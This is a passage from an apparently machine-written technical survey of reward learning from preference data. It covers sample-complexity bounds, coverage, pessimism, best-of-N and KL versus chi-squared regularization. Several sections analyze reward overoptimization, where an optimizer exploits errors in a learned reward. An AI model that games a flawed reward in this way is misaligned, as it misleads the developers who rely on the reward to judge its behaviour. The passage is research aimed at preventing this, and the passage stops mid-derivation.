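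They also took 10,000 pairs from each of four public preference datasets and fitted a separate linear reward for each dataset, using the fixed features of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They tested all four rewards on the same UltraFeedback pairs, which a separate reward model had relabelled.

| Training data | Average learned margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
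| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

With n held fixed, the error rate ranged from 18% to 26% across the four datasets. Connectivity helps explain why SHP did better than HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF despite its narrower margins. Those two concentrate on safety, while the test set consists of general instructions. Connectivity does not explain why UltraFeedback beat SHP, which Pukdee and colleagues attribute to UltraFeedback's wider margins. HH-RLHF did worse than PKU-SafeRLHF even though it has wider margins and higher connectivity, but the gap of 0.8 points is within the noise of five training runs. The comparison is a weak test of the theory because it covers only four datasets, which also differ in their prompts and labellers.

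A developer can trade margin against connectivity when collecting data. In a common procedure, a judge picks the best of N outputs and the developer pairs it with one of the others. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, show that a larger N widens margins and lowers connectivity. In the simplest version, the rejected output is an independent draw from the base policy. The fitted reward's margin between outputs at the 90th and 50th percentiles of true reward is then (N − 1) × log(0.9/0.5), which is 0.59 for N = 2 and 4.1 for N = 8. But the chosen output comes from the worse half of the distribution a quarter of the time for N = 2 and only once in 256 times for N = 8, so comparisons within that half almost disappear. Pukdee et al. recommend a large N when labels are scarce and a smaller one when labels are plentiful, although picking the best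 of eight is more work for the judge.

### Rankings of several outputs

Labellers can also rank K outputs at once. The Plackett-Luce model extends Bradley-Terry to such rankings. It assumes the labeller picks each output as the best with probability proportional to exp(reward), then chooses among the remaining outputs in the same way until all are ranked. A ranking of K outputs implies K(K − 1)/2 pairwise results, which is 6 for K = 4 and 21 for K = 7. These results are not independent, and they carry less information than the same number of separate comparisons.

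In large-sample theory, a full ranking of K outputs is worth 2 × (K − 1 − 1/2 − … − 1/K) separate comparisons when the outputs have nearly equal rewards and independently drawn features. That is 3.8 comparisons for K = 4 and 8.8 for K = 7. Many developers instead split the ranking into pairs and fit the ordinary logistic loss, which reduces these values to 3.6 and 7.9. Zhu and colleagues prove in general that the full-ranking method is more efficient for large n, but splitting loses little efficiency at these values of K. Counting the 21 pairs implied by a ranking of seven outputs as 21 separate comparisons overstates n by a factor of more than two.

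Ranking outputs mostly reduces how much a labeller has to read. Ranking seven outputs yields as much information as nine separate comparisons, which would require reading eighteen outputs. Ranking may not reduce the number of judgments, because sorting seven outputs can take thirteen or more pairwise decisions.

Asking the labeller to name only the best of K outputs gains little. By the same calculation, the answer is worth 2 × (1 − 1/K) comparisons, which is less than two however large K is. *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model* (2018) proves that finding a nearly best item from such answers takes the same order of queries for every set size. *Active Ranking with Subset-wise Preferences* (2018) proves the same for finding a nearly correct full ranking, and shows that the number of queries falls by a factor of about m if each answer ranks the top m items in the set.

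For linear rewards, Zhu and colleagues' bound for the full-ranking method gets worse as K, the number of outputs per ranking, grows. It multiplies d/n by a factor of K⁴, which they regard as probably loose. In *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, Lee, Yi and Oh (2025) later proved a regret bound of order d/√(TK) for T rankings of K outputs each, so the number of rankings needed for a given regret is inversely proportional to K.

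All of this assumes that people rank outputs as the Plackett-Luce model describes. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023) obtains about K/2 independent comparisons from one query by including several copies of the same two outputs, but cautions that the gain may be an artifact of the model. A person is unlikely to judge each copy independently.

### Rewards that learn their own features

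Training the whole network makes the reward nonlinear in its parameters. For this case, the bound of Zhu and colleagues includes a term that does not vanish as n grows. *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) removes this term and recovers an error of order √(d/n), where d is now the number of parameters. The result requires the comparisons to cover every direction in parameter space, meaning that a small step in any direction changes at least one of the compared margins to first order. Each comparison covers one direction, so the condition fails whenever n is smaller than d. A model with 8 billion parameters would need at least 8 billion comparisons to meet it.

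A different approach assumes that the true reward is smooth and lets the network approximate it. Let q be the number of inputs to the reward and s its smoothness, roughly the number of times it can be differentiated. Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, bound the regret of the policy that picks the highest-scoring output by a quantity that shrinks as

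n^(−s / ((q + 2s)(3 − 2α))).

The number α, between 0 and 1, describes how clear the preferences are. The share of prompts on which the best output beats a given rival with probability below 1/2 + t must be at most a constant times t^(α/(1−α)). When α is near 1, near-ties almost never occur, and α = 0 imposes no condition.

With q = 10 inputs and s = 2, halving the bound takes 128 times as many comparisons when α is close to 1 and about 2 million times as many when α = 0. Clear preferences therefore help a great deal, but the number of inputs matters even more. With 4,096 inputs, the factor is 2²⁰⁵⁰, which has more than 600 digits, even when preferences are as clear as possible. Such bounds are useless for language models unless the reward depends on far fewer quantities than the network receives.

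The theorem also covers new prompts but not new outputs. It assumes a fixed list of outputs whose comparison graph is well connected, so every output on the list must appear in the data. In simulations, Luo and colleagues used two outputs, prompts of ten numbers and 16,384 training comparisons. As the network grew, regret fell and then rose again, staying close to its minimum over a broad range of sizes. When they replaced the win probabilities of 10% to 80% of the comparisons with random values between 0.4 and 0.6, regret rose as the share replaced increased.

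*How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues, 2026) studies a reward that depends only on a single weighted sum of q independent Gaussian inputs. The true reward is a fixed curve applied to that sum, so the network has one hidden direction to find. For the easier curves, the number of samples needed to begin aligning with that direction grows linearly with q, up to logarithmic factors, rather than exponentially. Aligning with it to within ε takes on the order of q/ε² samples.

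Their samples are noisy numerical scores, which usually carry more information than comparisons, so the counts are probably too low for preference data. Fitting the curve once the direction is known is slower. The part of the regret that comes from limited data falls only as the fourth root of the number of further samples, so halving it takes 16 times as many. This part also grows as the KL coefficient β falls, which makes optimization stronger. In the most favourable version of their bound, for a reward with an ordinary rounded peak, halving β takes about 45 times as many samples to keep this part unchanged, even if coverage gets no worse.

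## Why can a reward that fits its data still mislead the optimizer?

The bounds for linear rewards limit the error on pairs that resemble the labelled ones. An optimizer searches beyond those pairs for the outputs with the highest learned reward, and some of these may score highly only because the comparisons contain little information about them. Optimizing a learned reward can therefore produce a bad policy even when the reward predicts new comparisons almost perfectly.

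### A failure that more comparisons do not repair

Zhu and colleagues prove that a reward can fit its data and still mislead the optimizer, using an example with one prompt, four outputs and a linear reward. To illustrate, suppose feature 1 marks an invented source, which lowers the true reward by 1, and feature 2 marks a clear layout, which raises it by 0.1. Of the n comparisons, n − 1 are between outputs 1 and 2, and one is between outputs 2 and 3. None includes output 4, which is the best.

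Outputs 1 and 2 both invent a source, so comparing them provides information only about layout. For large n, the fitted weight on layout is close to its true value of 0.1. The weight on invented sources depends only on the one remaining comparison. Output 3 should win it, but at a margin of 1, output 2 wins 27% of the time. When output 2 wins, the logistic loss keeps falling as the weight on invented sources rises, until the weight vector reaches its maximum length, which is 2 in this example. The table gives the resulting scores for large n.

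| Output | Invents a source | Clear layout | True reward | Learned reward if 3 beats 2 | Learned reward if 2 beats 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | −0.9 | −1.36 | 1.46 |
| 2 | yes | no | −1 | −1.46 | 1.36 |
| 3 | no | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | no | yes | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

A policy that returns the highest-scoring output picks output 4 if the single comparison comes out right and output 1 if it comes out wrong. Output 1 is worth 1 less than output 4, so the expected regret approaches 0.27. Zhu and colleagues prove a looser lower bound of 0.1 for every n above 1. A million more comparisons of outputs 1 and 2 would not help, but comparing outputs 2 and 3 eleven times instead of once would cut the chance of a wrong majority from 27% to just under 5%.

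Testing the learned reward on new comparisons collected the same way would not reveal the error, because nearly all of them would again be between output 1 and output 2.

The example is extreme, since only one comparison bears on invented sources even when n is a million. If even a small fixed share of the comparisons did, the policy would be right once n was large enough. Zhu and colleagues link their result to the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues measured, but the proof shows only that such a failure can happen, not that it explains those experiments.

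The comparisons almost exactly determine the best output's margin over output 3, which is the weight on layout, but they fail to rule out outputs 1 and 2. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025), a survey of learning from data collected in advance, gives the general condition. Maximizing a point estimate is safe if the data cover both the best policy and the policy that the optimizer ends up choosing. Nobody knows beforehand which policy the optimizer will choose, so theorists usually assume all-policy coverage, which means that the data cover every policy it might choose. Single-policy coverage is a much weaker assumption that concerns only the best policy, or whichever comparison policy one wants to match.

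### Two measures of coverage

For linear rewards, coverage is a norm in feature space. Let w be the average feature vector of a policy's outputs minus a reference vector v. With Σ again the average of zzᵀ over the feature differences z of the compared pairs, the coverage norm is

Λ = √(wᵀΣ⁻¹w).

A small Λ means good coverage. In the four-output example, with v equal to the features of output 3, Λ is almost exactly 1 for output 4 and about √n for outputs 1 and 2. The error in a policy's average learned reward is at most Λ times the error in the weights, and the error in the weights shrinks as 1/√n. For output 4, this product goes to zero. For outputs 1 and 2, the growth in Λ cancels the decrease in the weight error, and the error in the average learned reward never shrinks.

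The reference vector v is needed because comparisons determine only differences in reward. Suppose two outputs have features (1, 1) and (1, 0). The first feature never varies, so comparisons give no information about its weight, and with v = 0 both outputs have an infinite Λ. With v = (1, 0), their norms are 1 and 0. Subtracting v from every feature vector does not change which policy is best. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as v.

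The other measure needs no features. Let μ be the distribution of labelled outputs. Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, define the coefficient of a policy π as

C = average of π(y)/μ(y) over outputs y drawn from π.

If π equals μ, then C is 1. If π always returns an output that makes up 1% of the labelled ones, C is 100. C is infinite if π produces anything that μ never does, so by this measure the data do not cover output 4 at all. The density ratio ignores similarity between outputs. Λ accounts for it, but depends on having the right features.

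The density ratio converts an error on the labelled distribution into an error under the new policy. Write e(y) for the learned reward of output y minus its true reward. Reweighting gives

average of e under π = average of (π/μ) × e under μ.

The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality limits the average of a product to the product of the two root mean squares, so the size of this error is at most

√(average of (π/μ)² under μ) × √(average of e² under μ).

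Averaging (π/μ)² under μ is the same as averaging π/μ under π, which gives C. Therefore

|average error under π| ≤ √(C × mean squared error under μ).

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tighten this bound slightly in *Pointwise or Pairwise*. Adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt doesn't change any decision, so they shift the errors to average zero under μ, which replaces C with C − 1. The bound is then zero when π equals μ, as it should be. If each labelled pair consists of two independent draws from μ, the mean squared error of the scores after this shift is half the mean squared error of the margins.

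The inequality can hold with equality. Suppose the learned reward is exact except for one output, which makes up 1 in 10,000 of the labelled distribution and scores 10 units too high. The mean squared error is 0.01, so the root-mean-square error is 0.1. A policy that always returns this output has C = 10,000, and the bound on its error is √(10,000 × 0.01) = 10, which equals its actual error. A test set of 1,000 labelled outputs has about a 90% chance of missing this output, but an optimizer tends to favor it because its score is too high.

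Regret involves two such errors, since the learned reward may score the best policy too low and the chosen policy too high. Lee and colleagues show that the policy that maximizes the learned reward has regret of at most 2√(C − 1) times the root mean squared error. Their C is the average over prompts of 1/μ(y), where y is the rarest output that any function in the fitted class could rank first. A flexible class can rank almost any output first, so C may be very large.

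Poor coverage of the best output is a problem for any method that learns only from comparisons of the base policy's outputs. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) describes an earlier argument that such methods need roughly C comparisons to learn the best policy, because the best output may otherwise never appear. If the base policy produces it once in 10,000 draws, 1,000 comparisons (2,000 draws) have only an 18% chance of including it. The paper also proves a lower bound for these methods that depends on both coverage and dimension.

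### Optimizing a lower bound instead of an estimate

Pessimism removes the need to cover every policy the optimizer might choose. Zhu and colleagues' version for linear rewards has four steps.

1. Fit the weights θ̂ by minimizing the logistic loss.
2. Form a confidence set of all weight vectors within a distance f of θ̂, using the norm from the estimation bound. Set f equal to that bound, so that the set contains the true weights with probability at least 1 − δ.
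3. For each policy, find the lowest average reward that any weight vector in the set gives it, relative to v. Apart from the cap on the weights, this is the policy's average learned reward minus f × Λ.
4. Return the policy with the highest such lower bound.

Suppose the single comparison in the four-output example favors the worse output. One vote is weak evidence, so the confidence set still contains the true weights, under which an invented source lowers the reward by 1. The lower bound for output 1 is therefore no higher than its true reward of −0.9. The lower bound is exactly 0 for output 3, the reference, and about 0.1 − f for output 4. With few comparisons, f is above 0.1, so the algorithm returns output 3, for a regret of 0.1. After a few thousand comparisons, f falls below 0.1 and the algorithm returns output 4.

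The regret bound follows from splitting the regret into three parts. Write J for a policy's true average reward relative to v and L for its lower bound, and let π* be the best policy and π̂ the one returned. Then

regret = [J(π*) − L(π*)] + [L(π*) − L(π̂)] + [L(π̂) − J(π̂)].

The second bracket is at most zero because π̂ has the highest lower bound. The third is at most zero whenever L really is a lower bound. Only the first bracket remains, and it is at most 2f × Λ(π*). With λ = 0, which is allowed if the comparisons cover every feature direction, the regret is therefore at most a constant times

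Λ(π*) × √((d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n)).

The guarantee for pessimism doesn't depend on how well the data cover policies other than the best one, π*. Jiang and Xie compare this to choosing among several options with noisy estimates. If a method chooses by point estimates, its loss depends on the worst error over all options. If it chooses by lower bounds, its loss depends only on its uncertainty about the best option. The argument also works with any other policy in place of π*, so if the data cover the best policy badly but a merely good one well, pessimism still does nearly as well as the good one.

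No method can do much better in the worst case. For d > 6, Λ ≥ 2 and n above a constant times dΛ², Zhu and colleagues prove that every method has regret of at least order Λ√(d/n) on some problem with coverage norm at most Λ. They construct d/3 prompts with three outputs each. On each prompt, the first output is better or worse than the second by a small amount Δ, and only a share 2/Λ² of the comparisons involve the first output. That leaves 6n/(dΛ²) informative comparisons per prompt. Detecting a difference of Δ takes on the order of 1/Δ² comparisons, so a developer with fewer than about dΛ²/Δ² comparisons in total has to guess on many prompts.

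### The count, and why it is not a recipe

Setting Λ√(d/n) equal to a regret tolerance ε gives a number of comparisons of order

n ≈ dΛ²/ε².

For d = 1,000 features, Λ = 2 and ε = 0.1, dΛ²/ε² is 1,000 × 4 / 0.01 = 400,000. Halving the tolerance ε raises it to 1.6 million, while keeping ε at 0.1 and raising Λ to 20 raises it to 40 million.

The factor d comes from letting the optimizer choose a policy after seeing the data. By large-sample theory, when Λ = 2, about 1,600 comparisons of nearly equal outputs are enough to estimate, with a standard error of 0.1, the average reward of one policy fixed in advance. Checking a single finished policy is therefore far easier than searching for the best one.

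Coverage can matter more than the number of features. The survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a simple model with d = 5 whose data barely overlap with the best policy, giving a coverage coefficient of 10,000. Putting Λ² = 10,000 and ε = 0.1 into the formula above gives 5 million comparisons, more than twelve times the count for 1,000 well-covered features. According to the survey, coverage is usually the limiting factor when learning from data collected in advance.

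The figure of 400,000 comparisons is an order-of-magnitude estimate that omits an unknown constant factor. Large-sample theory suggests that this factor is about 16 for pessimism when the compared outputs have nearly equal rewards, which raises the count to roughly 7 million at 95% confidence. The upper and lower bounds match only if we treat the range of rewards as a constant, because only the upper bound contains the factor 1/γ².

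A developer also can't look up the inputs, because Λ depends on the features of the best policy's outputs and nobody has that policy. Training the whole network also changes the features, so neither d nor Λ has a clear value. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that it may not be possible to implement their algorithm directly for a neural network. They see the common practice of penalizing departures from the base policy as a rough substitute, since it keeps the policy near outputs that the data cover. Lee and colleagues raise a similar problem with the density-ratio version, which requires the developer to know the size of the reward error and the value of C for every candidate policy.

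### Reward functions that are not linear

*Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) extends the guarantee to any class of reward functions with values between 0 and R that contains the true reward. It defines coverage using two errors of a reward function: its average error in the margin between the comparison policy's outputs and a baseline policy's, and its root mean squared margin error on the labelled pairs. The coverage coefficient is the largest ratio of the first error to the second over all functions in the class. For an unrestricted linear class, this coefficient equals Λ with v set to the baseline's average features, so we also write Λ for the general case.

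Their algorithm avoids an explicit confidence set. For each policy, it finds the reward function that minimizes

logistic loss + η × (policy's average reward − baseline's average reward),

together with a KL term, and then it returns the policy for which this minimum is highest. Lowering a policy's reward increases the logistic loss only if the comparisons contradict it, so policies that the data cover poorly end up with low values. The regret is at most

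[√6 × (1 + e^R)² × (Λ² + 1) × √(log(N/δ)) + 4 × KL] / (4√n).

N is the covering number, the number of functions needed to approximate every function in the class closely, and log N takes the place of d. The KL term is the divergence of the comparison policy from the base policy. For R = 1, Λ = 2, log(N/δ) = 1,000 and a tolerance of 0.1, the formula requires about 180 million comparisons even without the KL term. The count grows as Λ⁴ instead of Λ² because a developer would not know Λ, so Liu and colleagues set the weight η without it.

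The practical advantage of Liu and colleagues' algorithm is that, under some conditions on the class, it reduces to direct preference optimization (DPO) with an added loss for imitating the baseline's outputs. They use the preferred answers in the dataset as those outputs. They illustrate the need for the imitation loss with three outputs, a, b and c, whose true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0. The base policy produces a and b equally often and c 10% of the time, and the only comparison favours a over b. The DPO loss depends only on the ratio of the probabilities of a and b, so any policy that never returns b minimizes it, including one that returns the worst output, c, half the time. The imitation loss pushes all the probability onto a. In experiments with two 7-billion-parameter models, their method scored higher than plain DPO.

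Plain DPO also has a guarantee, but it depends on the largest C of any policy in the class. Viano and colleagues show that if the labelled outputs come from the base policy, adding a further penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, which equals C − 1, makes the guarantee depend on the C of the optimal policy instead. They also report that this penalty can make training numerically unstable. Their main proposal is to record how much better the chosen output is, as well as which one won. If these ratings are accurate enough, the bound grows polynomially instead of exponentially with the reward range, but it still depends on coverage in the same way.

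### When the best output leads by a clear gap

A regret of order 1/√n describes the worst case. Chen and Tan (2024), in *On the Exponential Convergence for Offline RLHF with Pairwise Comparisons*, show that regret can fall much faster on a fixed problem with linear rewards, a finite list of prompts and outputs, and a unique best output for each prompt. For each rival of the best output, let Δ be the best output's lead in true reward. Let V be zᵀΣ⁻¹z, where z is the feature difference between the two, so that V is the square of a coverage norm. The hardness of the problem is

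H = largest value of V/Δ² over all prompts and rivals.

Their algorithm estimates each margin by combining the win rates of the compared pairs, weighted to minimize variance, and returns the output that beats all the others. For large enough n, its expected regret is at most exp(−n/(cH)), where the constant c depends on the reward range. They also prove that no method can improve the exponent by more than a constant factor across all problems.

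Suppose V is 4 and the best output leads its rival by 0.5, so H is 16. When the compared outputs have similar rewards, large-sample theory bounds the chance of ranking the pair wrongly by about exp(−n/(8H)). With 1,280 comparisons, this bound is e⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. If the lead is only 0.05, the same bound requires 128,000 comparisons. Doubling n squares this bound. If regret instead shrank at a 1/√n rate, doubling n would reduce it by only 29%.

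This is consistent with the lower bound of order Λ√(d/n), because Chen and Tan keep the problem fixed as n grows. The proof of the lower bound uses a new problem for each n, with a gap just too small to detect.

The faster rate does not remove the coverage problem, because H depends on how well the data distinguish the best output from every rival. In the four-output example, V for output 1 equals n and Δ equals 1, so H grows in proportion to n and the exponent n/H stays at 1. Chen and Tan also prove that if some needed feature difference is not a combination of the compared ones, no method can drive regret to zero on every such problem.

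For an open-ended prompt, a language model can usually produce many answers of nearly the same quality, which makes the smallest Δ very small and H very large. Confusing two such answers barely lowers the quality of the output, but H doesn't reflect this. The exponential rate is therefore more useful for tasks with one clearly best answer, while the slower 1/√n rate is more realistic for other tasks.

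## How fast do the guarantees weaken as optimization gets stronger?

The error in a policy's average learned reward is at most √(C × mean squared error), where C is the coverage coefficient. More comparisons reduce the mean squared error, but stronger optimization raises C, so the number of comparisons needed depends on how fast C grows.

### A worst-case calculation for best-of-N

Best-of-N can return an output only if it appears among the N draws, which happens with probability at most N times the output's base probability. The density ratio of best-of-N to the base policy is therefore at most N, so C is also at most N. If ties are rare, C is N²/(2N − 1), or about N/2. When the labelled outputs come from the base policy, the error in the average learned reward is at most √N times the root-mean-square error.

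Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and 10,000 comparisons have reduced the root-mean-square error to 0.05. The table gives the resulting bound and the number of comparisons, n, needed to keep that bound at 0.1 if the squared error falls as 1/n.

| N | KL divergence (nats) | Bound on the error | Comparisons for a bound of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 10,000 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 0.5 | 250,000 |
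| 400 | 5.0 | 1 | 1 million |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | 5 | 25 million |

The bound is vacuous from N = 400 on, because no reward on this scale can be wrong by more than 1. The number of comparisons needed, shown in the last column, grows in proportion to N. Best-of-N uses about log N − 1 nats of KL, so this number grows exponentially with the KL budget, by a factor of 2.7 for each extra nat.

This calculation gives the worst case, but errors close to it can occur. Suppose 1 in 400 of the base policy's outputs has a true reward of 0 but a learned reward of 1. The learned reward is exact for all other outputs, and their rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The root-mean-square error is then √(1/400) = 0.05. Best-of-N returns a misscored output whenever the N draws include one, which happens 1% of the time for N = 4, 22% for N = 100 and 63% for N = 400. The average error at N = 400 is 0.63, not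 far below the bound of 1.

If the learned reward were instead wrong by 0.05 on every output, the root-mean-square error would be the same, but no policy could have an average error above 0.05. Optimization does the most damage when the error is concentrated on a few outputs with high scores.

The prompts may also change between labelling and use. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, bound the coverage factor by a prompt factor times an output factor. For example, if 10% of the labelled prompts but 40% of the users' prompts concern medicine, the bound rises by a factor of √2. The developer then needs twice as many comparisons, on top of the increase due to N.

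### How much of the loss is avoidable?

Huang and colleagues take the base policy and the learned reward as given and ask what the best possible selection method could achieve. Let ε be the root-mean-square error and C the coverage coefficient of the comparison policy. For C of at least 16, they prove that every method has a regret of at least

¼ × √(C × ε²)

on some problem. With C = 100 and ε = 0.05, that is 0.125. Extra computation cannot lower this figure, so the developer needs either a more accurate reward or a base policy that produces good outputs more often. The result applies to methods that see only the learned scores. A method that also sees the comparisons, such as the pessimistic algorithm of Zhu and colleagues, can take into account which scores are uncertain.

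Best-of-N does not always reach this limit. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a large enough N, Huang and colleagues bound its regret by a constant times

C × log(1/ε) / N + √N × ε.

The term with N in the denominator is the regret from drawing too few outputs to find a good one, and the other term is the √N error calculated above. Ignoring logarithms, the best N is of order (C/ε)^(2/3), which gives a regret of order (C × ε²)^(1/3). If ε² falls as 1/n, halving this regret takes eight times as many comparisons, whereas halving √(C × ε²) takes four times as many.

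Better analysis would not remove the gap, because Huang and colleagues construct, for every N, a problem with C close to constant on which best-of-N has regret of at least order ε^(2/3), up to logarithms. Best-of-N has this weakness because N controls both how widely it searches and how far it may depart from the base policy.

InferenceTimePessimism, their alternative, uses a separate parameter β for the departure. It approximates the policy that maximizes

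average learned reward − (β/2) × (C − 1),

where C is now that policy's own coverage coefficient, so this is a chi-squared penalty. The solution multiplies the base probability of each output by (r̂ − λ)/β, or by zero if this is negative, with λ set so that the probabilities sum to 1. The algorithm draws N outputs and estimates λ from their scores. It then goes through the outputs, accepts each with a probability proportional to its multiplier, and returns the first one it accepts.

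With β of order ε/√C, the regret is of order √(C × ε²), which matches the lower bound up to a constant. The algorithm needs on the order of √C/ε draws to reach this regret. Further draws only bring it closer to the same target policy, so the guarantee does not weaken as N grows. If the comparison policy is the base policy itself, then C = 1, and with β set to about ε, the resulting policy falls below the base policy by at most a constant times ε.

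Huang and colleagues tested both methods on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems in which the true reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. They used N = 8,192, or about 8 nats. The table shows the relative change in accuracy when the base policy was Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters.

| Reward model | Parameters | Best-of-8,192 | InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|---|
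| OASST | 1.4 billion | −12% | +4% |
| Gemma-RM | 2 billion | +22% | +25% |
| Llama-RM | 3 billion | +58% | +57% |
| ARMO-RM | 8 billion | +64% | +53% |

Huang and colleagues found that best-of-N lowered accuracy on GSM8K for all four base policies when they used OASST as the reward model, but raised it every time with the other three reward models. The √N bound is vacuous at N = 8,192 unless the root-mean-square error is below 0.011, so one could hardly have predicted these gains from it. Their comparison of best-of-N with InferenceTimePessimism also favours the latter, because they tuned β but left N at its maximum.

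Huang and colleagues suspect that a well-tuned best-of-N does about as well on these tasks because the answers are simply right or wrong. Suppose the base policy is right 10% of the time, and the comparison policy returns only correct answers, in the same proportions as the base policy. Every correct answer is then ten times as likely as before, so the largest density ratio and the average one, C, are both 10. They prove that best-of-N is nearly optimal if the largest ratio is no bigger than C. They expect a larger difference when answers vary in quality, as with written proofs.

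### Judging by win rate

Sriraman and Block reply that the weakness of best-of-N comes from measuring regret in units of true reward. They measure the learned reward's accuracy by its pairwise error e, the chance that it disagrees with the true reward about which of two base-policy outputs is better. Unlike the squared error, e rightly stays the same when every learned score is doubled, since best-of-N would still pick the same output.

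Because the density ratio is at most N, optimization can multiply the pairwise error by at most N. The win-rate regret of best-of-N is therefore at most of order

N × e × log(1/e) + shortfall.

The shortfall is the part of the comparison policy's probability that best-of-N cannot reproduce with N draws, which is the part above about N/log(1/e) times the base probability. Sriraman and Block prove a lower bound of the same form, without the logarithms, that applies to every method. So best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor.

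This is consistent with Huang and colleagues' lower bounds, which rely on outputs that are rare under the base policy but have a large effect on the average reward. Such outputs barely affect the win rate.

A large N still does harm. In the example with 1 worthless output in 400, the win rate against the base policy is 79% at N = 4 and peaks at about 91% near N = 20. It then falls to 77% at N = 100 and 37% at N = 400. Beyond about N = 275 the win rate is below 50%, which is worse than not optimizing at all.

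Sriraman and Block's remedy is to draw N outputs and return a random one from the N/M with the highest learned rewards, which keeps the density ratio at or below about M however large N becomes. With M = 20, the win rate in the example settles at about 93%. The developer has to choose M, just as they have to choose N in plain best-of-N. Sriraman and Block also construct problems on which the chi-squared method has a far higher win-rate regret than their own method. The chi-squared multipliers depend on the sizes of the learned scores, which do not factor into the win rate.

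If many pairs are nearly tied, the pairwise error e falls only as 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons, so holding N × e fixed requires n to grow as N². In practice, the bound overstates how many comparisons are needed, because confusing two nearly tied outputs usually lowers the win rate only slightly.

### What a small KL divergence can hide

Developers usually limit KL divergence instead of C during training. KL divergence uses the logarithm of the density ratio, so a few very large ratios raise it much less than they raise C.

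Suppose training moves 1% of the policy's probability onto outputs that together have a base probability of one in a million. The density ratio is 10,000 for these outputs and about 0.99 for the rest. Then

KL = 0.01 × log(10,000) + 0.99 × log(0.99) ≈ 0.08 nats,

C = 0.01 × 10,000 + 0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 101.

Best-of-2 uses 0.19 nats of KL, more than twice as much, but its C is only 1.3. Best-of-N reaches a C of 101 only when N is about 200.

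The measured divergence can be even smaller. Developers estimate it from sampled outputs, and a batch of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none of those outputs. Tang and colleagues note that a common way to stabilize training is to clip the logarithm of the ratio. Clipping it at 5 would halve the measured divergence in this example, to 0.04 nats.

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, this policy is nearly harmless, because moving 1% of the probability can lower the average true reward by at most 0.01. A KL limit of 1 nat allows more damage, since a policy within that limit can return the worthless outputs from the 1-in-400 example 26% of the time. Best-of-6 has about the same KL but returns them 1.5% of the time.

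The chi-squared penalty grows faster than the KL penalty at large probability ratios. Suppose β is 0.1 and nearly all outputs have a learned reward of 0, but one output with a base probability of one in a million has a learned reward of 1. KL-regularized training makes that output about 22,000 times as likely, so the policy returns it about 2% of the time. The chi-squared penalty makes it only about 11 times as likely.

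Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that this weakness of KL regularization contributes to overoptimization. DPO treats β times the logarithm of the density ratio as an output's reward, and their modified version, χPO, adds the ratio itself to the logarithm. Under χPO, the comparisons must support a reward of about 10,000β to make an output 10,000 times as likely, compared with 9.2β under DPO. χPO's guarantee depends on the C of the comparison policy alone, whereas KL-regularized training can fail to achieve such a guarantee for every choice of β.

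Huang, Zhan and colleagues also qualify Liu and colleagues' result on adding an imitation loss to DPO. They show that this combination can fail to give a single-policy guarantee unless the policy class meets a convexity condition, which language models do not satisfy. They also prove that if preferences do not follow a model such as Bradley-Terry, no method can give a guarantee that depends only on the coverage of one policy.

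### Light-tailed and heavy-tailed error

The √N bound holds even for the worst distribution of errors with a given mean square. If very large errors are rare enough, the guarantee weakens much more slowly. Best-of-N returns one of its N draws, so its error cannot exceed the largest error among them. How fast that maximum grows with N depends on the tail of the distribution, meaning how quickly the chance of an error above t falls as t increases.

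A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of a value above t eventually falls more slowly than every exponential e^(−at) with a > 0. The normal distribution is light-tailed, while a power law such as t^(−3) is heavy-tailed. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that when this chance falls like exp(−t^θ), the largest of N values grows no faster than (log N)^(1/θ). The table compares several tails, ignoring constants.

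| Chance of an error above t | Growth of the largest error | Increase from N = 10 to N = 1 million |
|---|---|---|
| exp(−t²), as for a normal distribution | √(log N) | 2.4 times |
| exp(−t) | log N | 6 times |
| exp(−√t) | (log N)² | 36 times |
| t^(−3) | N^(1/3) | 46 times |
| Any with a finite mean square | at most √N | 316 times |

If the errors are normally distributed, a standard inequality limits the average error to at most √(2K) times the standard deviation for every policy with a KL divergence of K, not only best-of-N. With a standard deviation of 0.05 and K = 8.2 nats, the bound is 0.2, whereas the √N calculation gave 5, which is too large to be informative. The number of comparisons then needs to grow only in proportion to K rather than exponentially.

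Under heavy tails, a KL budget gives no such protection. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if the learned reward is heavy-tailed under the base policy, some policy has an average learned reward as high as one likes and a KL divergence as close to zero as one likes. Their construction picks a threshold t and raises the chance of a reward above t to c/t. This adds at least about c to the average, however large t is. The cost is roughly

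(c/t) × log[(c/t) / (base chance of a reward above t)].

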